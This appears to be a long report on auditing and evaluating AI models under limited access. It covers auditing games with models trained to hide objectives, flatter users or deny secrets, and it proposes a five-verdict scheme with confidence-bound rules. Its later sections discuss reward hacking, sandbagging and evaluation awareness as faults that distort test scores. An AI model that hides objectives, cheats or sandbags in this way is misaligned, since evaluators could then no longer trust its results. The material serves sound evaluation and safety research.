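In some cases, more prompts might not help at all. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews 21 laws, frameworks and other governance documents, and argues that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, would not begin to escape human control, and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe. Yet the evidence governments accept is mostly behavioural tests and documents.

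Seth and Sankarapu's main argument is that a model which hides an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so no analysis of that record can tell them apart. They therefore consider behavioural evidence insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. They accept it for many other claims, such as that a model has a certain capability or that its bias stays within a measured limit.

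The argument is strongest for a model that can reliably recognise tests. If the model sometimes fails to recognise a test, a long series of clean results is some evidence that it is not hiding bad behaviour. These results do not amount to verification, but evaluators often have to work with weaker evidence.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This is impressive, but not enough to certify a model. If 10 out of 10,000 responses were deceptive, such a probe would flag nearly all 10 along with about 100 honest ones. Those flags would help an evaluator decide which responses to read. But the study's results wouldn't show that the probe worked on kinds of deception the researchers hadn't thought to include.

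The paper itself says that interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers, is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own. It proposes supplementing existing voluntary tests with probes and with comparisons of models before and after training. It also suggests activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run into another to see which ones change the answer. If the paper is right, an evaluator with full white-box access still couldn't verify that a model has no hidden objective, but would have better evidence than one without it.

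### The hidden-objective game

Researchers need to know the right answer to compare methods fairly, so they train models to have a hidden problem and ask investigators to find it. They call this an auditing game.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a game in which four teams tried to identify a model's hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to exploit known flaws in its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts that the teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Three teams succeeded, relying heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

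Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as evidence for interpretability tools. But only one team lost, so it is difficult to know which difference in access mattered, and Google DeepMind attributes most of the winners' success to the data. The game therefore supports the case for outside-the-box access at least as strongly as the case for white-box access.

A later experiment gives somewhat better evidence because it repeated the game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. In one run, an agent used the model's internals to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often,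 then confirmed this by testing the model. The researchers had used the same game to develop their agents, so the success rates may be too high.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on many more models. The researchers gave 14 hidden behaviours to versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour in two ways and, for each of these, used two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

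An AI agent then investigated each model with one extra tool or set of tools at a time. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool configuration.

Three of the black-box tools query a model in unusual ways. Prefilling supplies the start of the model's answer, which the model then has to continue. User persona sampling asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion removes the chat format and has the model continue plain text. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, another model wrote many varied prompts and the agent received all the results.

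| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The three black-box tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering, a white-box tool | 22.3% |

Honesty steering adds a pattern associated with honest answers to the model's activations. It was harmful overall because the steered models often admitted to problems they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Other white-box tools did better. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, while scaffolded text completion reached 86.6%.

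White-box tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On models with stronger training against confession, they reduced success by three to four percentage points on average. The black-box tools also lost much of their advantage on difficult models. When a model had both kinds of training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. AuditBench is therefore good evidence that scaffolded black-box tools find more on models like these, but it doesn't show that they can find a well-concealed behaviour.

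The averages also hide cases where one tool made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret, and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling. Another model praised the work of Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this. With scaffolded user persona sampling, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

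### When a model knows a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested similar tools on models that used a piece of information but denied knowing it. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without a tool's output. The results below are for prompts that asked for the secret directly.

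| What the model was hiding | What worked best |
|---|---|
| An encoded instruction in its prompt | Prefilling and user persona sampling, over 90% success |
| The user's gender | Prefilling and user persona sampling, over 90% success |
| A secret word it gave hints about | Nothing worked well; prefilling improved when combined with a request for the word in another language |

White-box tools also helped with the first two secrets, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations. When the auditor instead saw ordinary conversations, in which the model had to use what it knew, white-box tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings.

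In an earlier draft of the paper, white-box tools did very well on the secret word. The researchers had trained the test models without mixing in unrelated conversations, which left unusually clear traces of the secret in the activations. After they corrected this, the white-box tools lost their advantage. Readers of a comparison between black-box and white-box tools should therefore check how the researchers made the test models.

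The term "black-box" may also mislead evaluators about the methods that performed best. All of them work through text, but Cywiński and colleagues note that some require more than a standard interface. Prefilling, for example, means writing the start of the model's answer, so an evaluator with ordinary access can't use it if the developer's interface doesn't let customers do this. The evaluator should ask for prefilling access specifically, since it is a much smaller request than access to activations and could make a large difference.

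### When the model's own account is enough

The experiments so far do not separate whether a model will reveal its behaviour in text from whether its internals contain anything more. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated these questions in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models were trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and some were not trained to explain it. An AI agent saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others.

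| The model's explanations | Decisions only | Decisions and explanations | Decisions and the best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| None trained | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false, asking made the predictions slightly worse, and the best white-box tool improved them by 3.7 points. That tool used gradients to estimate how much each fact had affected the decision. Most other white-box tools scored within about one point of the result from using the decisions alone. Zhong and colleagues found that those tools mostly detected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the model had used them.

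Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that black-box investigations of medical models with planted biases succeeded more often when a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Adding any of the three white-box tools improved the results for racial bias, but adding steering made them worse for age bias.

Black-box access can be enough for a small system, even without explanations. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in 24 models that predicted outcomes for stroke patients from 25 facts about each. For example, some models underestimated the risk for one group. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could only submit patient data and read the predictions, but it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The researchers also gave it the weights of two unflawed neural networks and asked it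 to write a simpler formula that reproduced their predictions. Access to the weights barely improved the match, from 0.947 to 0.951 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

These conditions were much easier than those for testing a language model. There were only 25 inputs, the auditor received exact numerical predictions, and the underestimated groups included 6–13% of patients, so the auditor didn't need to find a one-in-a-million trigger. Even so, of the problems the auditor reported that the researchers could check, 15% were not in the model.

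### Access and the tools that use it

More access can't make an ideal evaluator worse off. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains, anyone with the weights can also calculate the token probabilities and run the model as a black box. Zhong and colleagues prove a version of this for their prediction task. If *I* is the information that a white-box tool adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the evaluator already knows from its queries and the model's explanations, then the best achievable accuracy satisfies

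0 ≤ gain from the tool ≤ √(*I*/2).

The gain can't be negative, and it is zero if the tool adds no information. So when AuditBench's agent did worse with white-box tools, the problem was how it used them. Sheshadri and colleagues report that some tools produced so much noise that the agent stopped pursuing better ideas, and that in other cases it saw the right evidence but misread it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, sparse autoencoders revealed features related to competitive programming, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also underused black-box tools, never using text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

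Better tools have already changed some results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved form of honesty steering. On AuditBench models trained on documents, the new tool found 83–91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 35–39% for the original tool with the same access and 42–44% without steering. The new tool did about as well as scaffolded text completion on the same kinds of model, although these models were the easier half of the benchmark.

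Fine-tuning has also produced promising results. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models it was tested on. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that clearly showed their documented behaviour, so the method was not tested on fainter behaviours. Other researchers are developing tools that describe activations in words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), such tools scored well above a black-box agent on models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved similar tools on auditing tasks and reduced their false claims, but found that too much training could make them worse at some of the tasks.

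All these comparisons use models with artificial problems, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that nobody knows how well the results carry over to problems that arise in normal training. The comparisons could make white-box tools look better or worse than they are. Narrow training can leave traces that make the tools look too good, as it did in Cywiński and colleagues' first draft. But Wang and colleagues found that narrow training can also damage a model's general abilities, and that one common white-box tool tended to work better on less damaged models.

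An evaluator with a short testing period should probably start with scaffolded black-box tools, since they are cheaper and have performed better so far. It should still ask for white-box access, because present white-box tools are weak partly because they are new, and an evaluator that finds something odd in a model's answers may need the internals to investigate it. AuditBench would be a weak reason for a developer to refuse, since it tested the tools of early 2026 as used by one AI agent, which is weak evidence about what a skilled team could do with the same access now.

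### When a black-box result can replace a white-box test

Whether a black-box result can replace a white-box test depends first on whether the black-box test found a problem. A confirmed failure can replace any white-box test for the same failure. For example, if testers get dangerous instructions out of a model by prompting it, the evaluator doesn't need to retrain the model to show that it has the knowledge.

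A black-box test that finds no problem can substitute for a white-box test only if the claim being tested concerns behaviour that the evaluator can observe and the tests cover the inputs to which the claim applies. The evaluator also needs evidence that the method would have found the problem if it existed, preferably from trying it on similar models with the problem deliberately planted.

A clean result is much stronger evidence when the method has a high detection rate. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, and that a model without it would always pass. If the method finds 96% of such behaviours, a clean result reduces the chance to about 0.4%. If it finds 58%, the chance is still 4.5%. At 22%, the average across tools on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%. Liu and Yang measured the 96% rate on small clinical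 models, so an evaluator can't apply it to a language model. There is no agreed threshold for a good enough detection rate, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

A clean black-box result that doesn't meet these conditions may still support a narrower claim. The evaluator should word that claim to match the test and record the original white-box test as "not run". If no black-box result bears on the original claim, the evaluator should record only "not run". A black-box result should never count as both itself and the missing white-box test, because this would make a model with restricted access look as thoroughly tested as an open one.

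| Planned test | Black-box result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Read token probabilities to check that a dangerous answer occurs less than 0.1% of the time | No such answer in 3,000 samples | The result stands in |
| Use gradients to find a prompt that defeats the refusals | Human testers find one | The result stands in: the failure exists |
| The same | Human testers find none in ten days | Narrower claim: these testers found none in ten days. Gradient search not run |
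| Retrain the model to bring out dangerous knowledge | The model already gives substantial help with its filters off | The result stands in: the knowledge is there |
| The same | The model gives no help with its filters off | Not run: prompting doesn't show what retraining would recover |
| Probe the activations for recognition of tests | The written reasoning mentions a test | The result stands in: the model recognised at least some tests |
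| The same | The written reasoning never mentions a test | Narrower claim: the model didn't write about being tested. Probe not run |

The second evaluator's developer offered neither fine-tuning nor access to activations, and two tests needed them. Those tests could still end in a clear failure if black-box testing exposed the problem. If black-box testing found no problem, both would remain "not run", with the missing access as the reason.

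## Giving each test a verdict

When testing ends, the evaluator with forty tests has to record one outcome for each. Many testing systems offer only pass and fail, and neither is correct for the eleven tests that produced no evidence or the two that ran but gave inconclusive results.

### Where missing results go

If a record has only two outcomes, a missing result has to become one of them. Two systems described in 2026 made opposite mistakes.

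*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) describes a testbed that the software company EPAM Systems built to choose models for particular business tasks. In one task, an AI agent translates code from one database system, Oracle, to another, PostgreSQL, and the testbed checks whether each translated unit installs and runs. During a network outage, the testbed couldn't reach the provider and scored the missing translations as bad ones. The outage produced 109 failures, none of which was evidence about the translations.

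*Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) describes the opposite mistake. Xu studied the automatic checks on an AI agent that builds interactive software from written requests. Some checks read the source code, while others load the finished build in a browser and probe it. When the system classified a build as unsafe to probe, it skipped the probe and recorded a pass.

Those skips were almost all on broken builds. Xu labelled a build "broken" if an AI judge rejected it or a user reported that it didn't work. Across four runs, the system skipped probes on 144 of 895 broken builds but only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. It skipped about 16% of broken builds, so no check that needed a running build could catch more than about 84% of them. A check that caught 90% of the broken builds it examined would catch only about 76% overall (0.84 × 0.90). The four runs came from one deployment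 and may share some builds, so other systems could have very different rates. But badly broken systems are often harder to test, so the same pattern could easily occur elsewhere.

A single extra category called "inconclusive" would keep missing results out of the passes and failures, but it would still combine very different situations. For the evaluator with forty tests, it would contain thirteen:

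| Tests | What happened | What the evaluator could do next |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The developer refused access | Negotiate, or accept a substitute |
| 3 | The evaluator never asked for access | Ask |
| 2 | Time and queries ran out | Get a longer period or a larger quota |
| 1 | A file was missing | Repair the test and run it |
| 1 | The result was too uncertain | Run more trials |
| 1 | The result could not be trusted | Change the test |

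The category would also mislead readers. If a developer refused access for five tests, calling them "inconclusive" would suggest that the evaluator had examined the model and found the evidence ambiguous. The evaluator would actually have no evidence from those tests, and the developer could have changed that by granting access.

### Five verdicts

Five verdicts are enough to keep these situations apart.

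| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The result meets a standard set in advance, and the test could have detected a problem | The model complies with none of 200 dangerous requests, when the limit is 5% |
| Fail | The result shows that the system does not meet the standard | It complies with 40 of the 200 |
| Inconclusive | The test ran, but its result does not settle the question | It complies with 8 of the 200 |
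| Not run, with the reason | The test applies but produced no evidence | The developer refused fine-tuning access |
| Not applicable | The test asks about something the system does not have or do | An image test of a model that accepts only text |

The evaluator can assign exactly one verdict by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first that gives an answer:

1. Does the system have or do the thing that the test asks about? If not, the verdict is "not applicable".
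2. Did the test produce any usable evidence about the system? If not, the verdict is "not run", and the evaluator records why.
3. Do results that the evaluator has checked meet the rule for failing? If so, the verdict is "fail".
4. Do the results meet the rule for passing, and would the test have shown a problem if there had been one? If so, the verdict is "pass".
5. If none of these applies, the verdict is "inconclusive".

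The answer to the first question depends on the system, not on what the evaluator can access. If a product accepts images but the evaluator's interface doesn't, an image test is "not run" rather than "not applicable". The answer can also depend on the claim being tested. If a developer sells no fine-tuning service, a test of whether customers could misuse one is not applicable, but a test of whether a thief could retrain stolen weights still applies. A developer may prefer "not applicable" to "not run" because it removes the test from the list of things the evaluator should have examined.

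For the second question, the evaluator needs to find out whether the system or the testing equipment caused a missing result. A failure in the evaluator's network is not evidence about the system, but if the product itself cuts off an answer, that may count against the system.

The evaluator considers failure before passing because some doubts affect only one of these verdicts. For example, a model's awareness that it is being evaluated weakens a pass, but if the model gives dangerous instructions anyway, it still fails. The evaluator still has to check a failure before counting it, as the 109 false failures show.

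The fourth question identifies tests that almost anything would pass. Grynets and colleagues recommend scoring an agent that does nothing before trusting a metric. When they tried this, an empty translation scored higher than their real agent on every headline metric they had published until then. One metric compared the translated code's output with Oracle's and treated two empty outputs as a perfect match. Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 units, so the empty translation matched it perfectly on those 11.

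Xu found a similar problem in a check for blank screens. Human reviewers had labelled 90 builds as blank, and the check flagged none of them. It reported a blank screen only if all the points in a sparse grid had nearly the same colour. Xu found that average brightness, which the check roughly approximated, distinguished poorly between blank and working builds, so a different cut-off would not have fixed the check. A pass was worthless even when the check ran properly. An evaluator can look for such problems by including a few cases with a known fault, as in the auditing games described earlier.

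### Why "not run" needs a reason

Evaluators need to know why a result is missing to decide what to do next, and the reason can also be evidence about the system. In Xu's four runs, 144 of the 145 skipped builds were broken. Xu had deliberately included many broken builds, so the proportion would be lower in ordinary use. But if only 10% of builds were broken and the skip rates stayed the same, about 95% of skipped builds would still be broken. A skip was therefore a strong warning sign, although the system recorded it as a pass.

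Medical researchers have encountered this too. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (2013), give the example of ultrasound scans of heart valves. Whether doctors could interpret a scan was related to the valve's weight, which increases as calcium builds up. Leaving out the unreadable scans would therefore have removed a particular group of patients.

An AI evaluator should be careful drawing similar conclusions from an access refusal. A developer may refuse because it expects a bad result, but it may also refuse every evaluator for security reasons. If the evaluator records "refused; developer cited security of the weights", readers can at least check that reason against the access the developer has allowed elsewhere.

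### Verdicts in telecommunications

Engineers who test communications equipment have used more than two verdicts for decades. ITU-T's *Recommendation X.290* (1995), also published as ISO/IEC 9646-1, describes how to test whether a product follows a protocol, the agreed rules systems use to communicate. It warns that a product that passes every test might still not follow the protocol. The testing glossary of ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, defines a test as inconclusive when its result supports neither a pass nor a fail.

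TTCN-3, a language for writing such tests, has five verdicts, which ETSI's *ES 201 873-1* (2021) defines as "none", "pass", "inconc" (inconclusive), "fail" and "error". A test can have several components that run at once, and each starts with "none". A component can change its verdict only for the worse, so "inconc" replaces "pass", and "fail" replaces both. The whole test gets the worst verdict among its components, so one inconclusive component is enough to prevent a pass.

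Only the testing system can set "error", which means that something went wrong while the test was running, such as the test exceeding its time limit. No other verdict can replace "error", so it overrides even a failure. This is sensible for automated equipment tests, where a fault in the testing system could have caused the apparent failure. An AI evaluator usually has a transcript and can check whether the failure was real. If a model gives usable weapon instructions in trial 12 and the testing software crashes in trial 50, the evaluator should read the transcript of trial 12 and record the failure if it is real.

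TTCN-3 has no verdict for a test that nobody started or one that doesn't apply. Testers decide which tests apply beforehand, using a supplier's checklist of the features a product supports. AI evaluators could do the same by asking the developer, before testing begins, for a list of the inputs, tools and services the system supports. That would make it harder to call an awkward test "not applicable" afterwards.

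### Verdicts for websites

The closest match to the five verdicts comes from web accessibility testing, which checks whether people with disabilities can use a site. The *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema*, from W3C, the main standards body for the web, provides a common format for exchanging test results. Its outcomes are "passed", "failed", "cantTell", "inapplicable" and "untested".

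"cantTell" usually means that an automatic check needs a human to decide. For example, a program can detect that an image has a text description but may not be able to judge whether the description is good. A "cantTell" result may therefore be temporary, whereas an AI test can remain inconclusive even after experts have studied every answer.

EARL separates tests that nobody ran from tests that gave no clear answer, but its definitions are too loose for evaluations with restricted access. W3C allows "inapplicable" when the test doesn't match the subject "or for any other reason", which an evaluator could stretch to cover a refusal. Testers can add a description to any result, but "untested" doesn't require one.

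### Inconclusive results in medicine

Shinkins and colleagues wanted researchers who study medical tests to stop classifying every result as either positive or negative. They reviewed evidence on 1,156 diagnostic accuracy studies and found that only 35% adequately reported whether any results were inconclusive.

Inconclusive results can be valid or invalid. An inconclusive result is valid if the laboratory carried out the test properly but the answer fell between positive and negative, as when a blood measurement lies in a range common to healthy and sick patients. Repeating the test should give much the same answer. An invalid result is missing or unreadable, perhaps because someone contaminated the sample, and repeating the test may solve the problem.

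Shinkins and colleagues recommend putting valid inconclusive results in the main table, next to the positives and negatives, and reporting invalid ones separately with their causes. Their example is a study of CT scans for bladder cancer in which technical failures made 5 of 747 results unreadable. The researchers excluded these results after finding that the failures were unrelated to whether patients had cancer, but still reported them.

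Another 111 scans, or 15%, were valid but inconclusive. If the researchers had excluded these too, they would have found that 99% of patients with a positive scan had cancer. But patients with an inconclusive scan would have needed a further examination, just like those with a positive one, so the researchers counted inconclusive scans as positive. This lowered the figure to 58%.

For AI evaluations, valid inconclusive results correspond to "inconclusive", and missing results correspond to "not run". Unreadable results can belong in either category. If a broken task environment prevented the model from attempting anything, the test was effectively not run. If the model answered every question but may have seen the answers in training, the evaluator has evidence but can't interpret it, so the test is inconclusive. The medical literature doesn't always make such distinctions. The review *Missing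 values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* identified 17 articles on methods, which mostly treated inconclusive results as a single group.

### StructureClaw's four outcomes

An AI benchmark shows why it helps to decide which checks apply before looking at the results. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 150 structural engineering scenarios, such as building a computer model of a steel frame and calculating how it responds to a load. Each scenario lists the checks it requires, and each check's outcome is "pass", "fail", "inapplicable" or "unavailable".

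A check is "inapplicable" only if the scenario didn't require it. It is "unavailable" if the scenario required it but no result could be recovered, for example because the agent ran out of time or the record was incomplete. Because the scenario determines which checks apply, nobody can excuse a missing result by deciding afterwards that the check was irrelevant. For example, 3 of the 50 scenarios based on images or drawings didn't require the agent to reconstruct a structure. With three attempts at each of the other 47, every agent's total for that check was 141, counting any missing results.

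Qin and colleagues count an unavailable result as a failure in the overall score. This makes sense because they are asking whether an agent can deliver a complete and checkable piece of engineering work. It would make less sense if the evaluator's own network had failed. Missing tests also cause other problems for a total score.

The benchmark also has a useful rule for requests that lack essential information. The agent shouldn't run an analysis, but a crashed agent wouldn't run one either. To pass, the agent must also show that it recognised the problem, such as by asking for the missing information. Safety evaluators should likewise count a refusal only when the reply shows one, because an empty reply to a dangerous request could be a refusal, a filter's block or a lost connection.

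The table shows roughly how the vocabularies correspond.

| Verdict here | TTCN-3 | EARL | Diagnostic medicine | StructureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | pass | passed | Negative | pass |
| Fail | fail | failed | Positive | fail |
| Inconclusive | inconc | cantTell | Valid inconclusive; some unreadable results | No equivalent |
| Not run | error, if the test started and broke | untested | Missing; other unreadable results | unavailable |
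| Not applicable | Removed before testing | inapplicable | No equivalent | inapplicable |

Readers can't rely on a test's label alone. After the outage, Grynets and colleagues changed their system to label such cases "INCONCLUSIVE", which they define as unavailable infrastructure. In this report's terms, those tests were not run.

### When a count is low enough to pass

Many safety tests count how often something goes wrong. Suppose a model passes a test if it complies with fewer than 5% of a certain kind of dangerous request. The evaluator sends 40 requests, and the model complies with none. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% would also comply with none of them about 13% of the time (0.95 to the power of 40). The result is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether the model's true rate is below 5%.

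The evaluator can account for this by calculating confidence bounds, which show what true rates are reasonably consistent with the result. The rule is then:

- pass if the upper bound is below the limit;
- fail if the lower bound is above the limit;
- otherwise, inconclusive.

For *k* failures in *n* trials, the exact 95% upper bound is the true rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. The lower bound is the rate at which *k* or more failures would occur only 5% of the time. With no failures, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound has a simple formula:

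upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

These are one-sided bounds, so each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. A model therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing if its true rate is at or above the limit, and at most a 5% chance of failing if its true rate is at or below the limit.

| Failures | Trials | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0% | 0% | 7.2% | Inconclusive |
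| 0 | 59 | 0% | 0% | 4.95% | Pass |
| 1 | 60 | 1.7% | 0.1% | 7.7% | Inconclusive |
| 8 | 60 | 13.3% | 6.8% | 22.8% | Fail |

If the evaluator passed every model with an observed rate of 5% or less, a 40-trial test would pass a model with a true rate of 8% about 37% of the time. The stricter rule may seem harsh in the third row, where the observed rate is only a third of the limit. Whether it is worth the extra trials depends on how much harm a wrongly passed model could do.

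The same rule works for other measurements that have a confidence interval. METR's two-sided 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, so a test with a limit of 100 hours would have been inconclusive. That interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so it is slightly stricter than the rule above.

The bounds account only for chance. They don't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing, and they hold only if the trials are independent and represent the requests covered by the claim. Asking 3 questions 20 times each gives 60 answers but little evidence of how the model would handle a fourth question. Qin and colleagues averaged the three attempts at each scenario before calculating their intervals, so that repeated attempts didn't count as separate scenarios.

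### Choosing the number of trials

An evaluator should check before testing that a pass is possible. With 40 trials and a 5% limit, it isn't. Five or more failures would give a fail, and any smaller number would be inconclusive. The smallest number of trials that allows a pass is

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − limit), rounded up.

This gives 59 trials for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the limit gives roughly the same numbers.

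The minimum leaves no room for even one failure, so a good model could easily miss out on a pass. If its true failure rate is 1%, it has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. More trials allow a few failures and make a clear result more likely:

| Trials | Pass with at most | Fail with at least | Chance of a pass if the true rate is 1% | Chance of a pass if the true rate is 2% |
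|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 failures | 7 failures | 55% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 9 | 76% | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 11 | 87% | 55% |
| 153 | 3 | 13 | 93% | 63% |
| 181 | 4 | 15 | 96% | 70% |

To choose a row, the evaluator needs a rough estimate of the model's true rate, perhaps from an earlier version or a small pilot. If the evaluator expects a rate of about 1% and wants at least a 90% chance of a pass, it should plan 153 trials. If the rate is close to the limit, even the most trials the evaluator can run may not produce a verdict, and it might do better to use its queries on another test.

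Some trials may not finish. Suppose the evaluator plans 100 trials and completes 90 without a failure, while the other 10 time out. The 90 completed trials give an upper bound of 3.3%, which is low enough to pass. But if all 10 missing trials had been failures, the verdict would have been a fail. Unless the evaluator can show that the timeouts were unrelated to how the model would have answered, the verdict should be "inconclusive". Xu's results are a good reason for caution, since nearly all the skipped builds were broken. If the evaluator had completed 92 of 93 trials and seen no failures, it could record a pass, because the missing trial couldn't have changed the verdict.

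### Setting the rules before the test

An evaluator that chooses the rules after seeing the results can often get the verdict it wants. Suppose a model has no failures in 50 trials. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8%, so the test is inconclusive if the limit is 5%. If the evaluator switches to 90% confidence, the bound falls to 4.5% and the model passes. Raising the limit to 6% would also let the model pass. Either choice might have been reasonable beforehand, but making it afterwards removes the protection the rule was meant to give.

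Adding trials until the model passes is harder to recognise as a problem, because more evidence usually helps. Suppose an evaluator runs 59 trials, extends the test to 93 if the model hasn't passed, and extends it to 124 if it still hasn't, using the pass rule from the table each time. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% then has about a 9% chance of passing, although each rule on its own limits that chance to 5%. Further extensions would increase the chance again.

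The evaluator can still allow for a second look if it plans one. A simple method is to split the permitted error between the two looks, using 97.5% bounds for each. The first look then needs 72 trials without a failure instead of 59, but the evaluator avoids having to plan a very large test for every model.

Grynets and colleagues follow a similar practice when they change their database translation agent. Before each run, they record the change, the check it must pass and the units it should improve. They also have to explain every other unit whose status changes. Of 46 changes, they confirmed 26, found 8 partly successful and 3 unsuccessful, and recorded 1 as inconclusive. The other 8 were awaiting a full run. Keeping the unsuccessful changes on record prevents the team from reporting only the ones that worked.

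Before testing a model, an evaluator should write down the claim, the limit, the confidence level, the number of trials, and how it will treat unfinished trials and unclear answers. A dated copy held by someone else would let readers check that these rules didn't change. The developer can see the rules without making the test easier to game, but it should probably not see the exact questions.

Even with fixed rules, a large suite will produce some wrong verdicts. If a model's true failure rate were exactly at the limit on all forty tests, up to two would pass by chance on average. Xu had to correct for this problem when screening 13 checks for their ability to distinguish broken builds from acceptable ones. One check looked promising by itself, with a 3.5% probability of a result at least that strong arising by chance, but correcting for the number of checks raised this to 39%. If one wrong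 pass could lead to serious harm, the evaluator can require stronger evidence for each test, but this means running more trials or accepting more inconclusive results.

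## Handling tests that ran but settled nothing

One of the evaluator's forty tests gave a precise number that the evaluator couldn't trust because the test had a fault. More trials help when a result is uncertain, but here they would repeat the fault. The evaluator needs to find it and work out whether it made the number too high or too low, because a number that is wrong in a known direction can still support a claim.

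### Getting bounds from a faulty score

Suppose a test consists of 100 hacking tasks, and a model fails the test if it can solve more than a certain share of them. The model solves 50 tasks honestly and tries another 20 without solving them. It cheats to get the right answer on 18 and refuses the last 12. Nobody knows how many of those 30 tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting them all as unsolved gives a score of 50%, and counting them all as solved gives 80%. Leaving chance aside, the model's real ability lies somewhere in that range.

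If the limit is 40%, the model fails because even the lower figure is above it. If the limit is 90%, the model passes because even the higher figure is below it. A limit of 60% falls between the two figures, so the test is inconclusive. A lower bound can only show that a model is dangerous, and an upper bound can only clear it.

Dropping the 30 doubtful attempts gives a score of 50 out of 70, or 71%. That figure is right only if the model would have solved the doubtful tasks at the same rate as the others. It may well have cheated most on the tasks it found hardest, in which case 71% is too high.

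OpenAI's May 2026 playbook lists five problems to check for in every assessment: reward hacking (which other evaluators call cheating), refusals, contamination, broken problems and sandbagging. It discusses evaluation awareness as part of sandbagging, but a model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual, so it helps to check for awareness separately. The table also includes tests that are too easy.

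| Problem | Effect on the result | How it shows | How to check | What the evaluator can still claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Ability looks too high | Success by a forbidden route | Read the successful attempts | At least the ability shown in honest successes |
| Refusals | Ability looks too low | Apologies, or attempts that stop early | Search the failed attempts; test a helpful-only version | At least the ability shown |
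| Contamination | Ability looks too high | The model recites details of a task before solving it | Write new questions of equal difficulty | At most the ability shown |
| Broken tasks | Either direction | Every model fails, or an empty answer passes | Have a person attempt the task | Only what the intact tasks show |
| Sandbagging | Ability looks too low | Scores fall when a high score would cost the model something | Compare scores with and without that incentive | At least the ability shown |
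| Evaluation awareness | Behaviour usually looks too good | The reasoning mentions a test | Make the test more realistic; examine the activations | Any bad behaviour that occurred |
| Test too easy | Ability looks too low | Very few failures | Add harder tasks | At least the ability shown |

### Refusals, broken tasks and contamination

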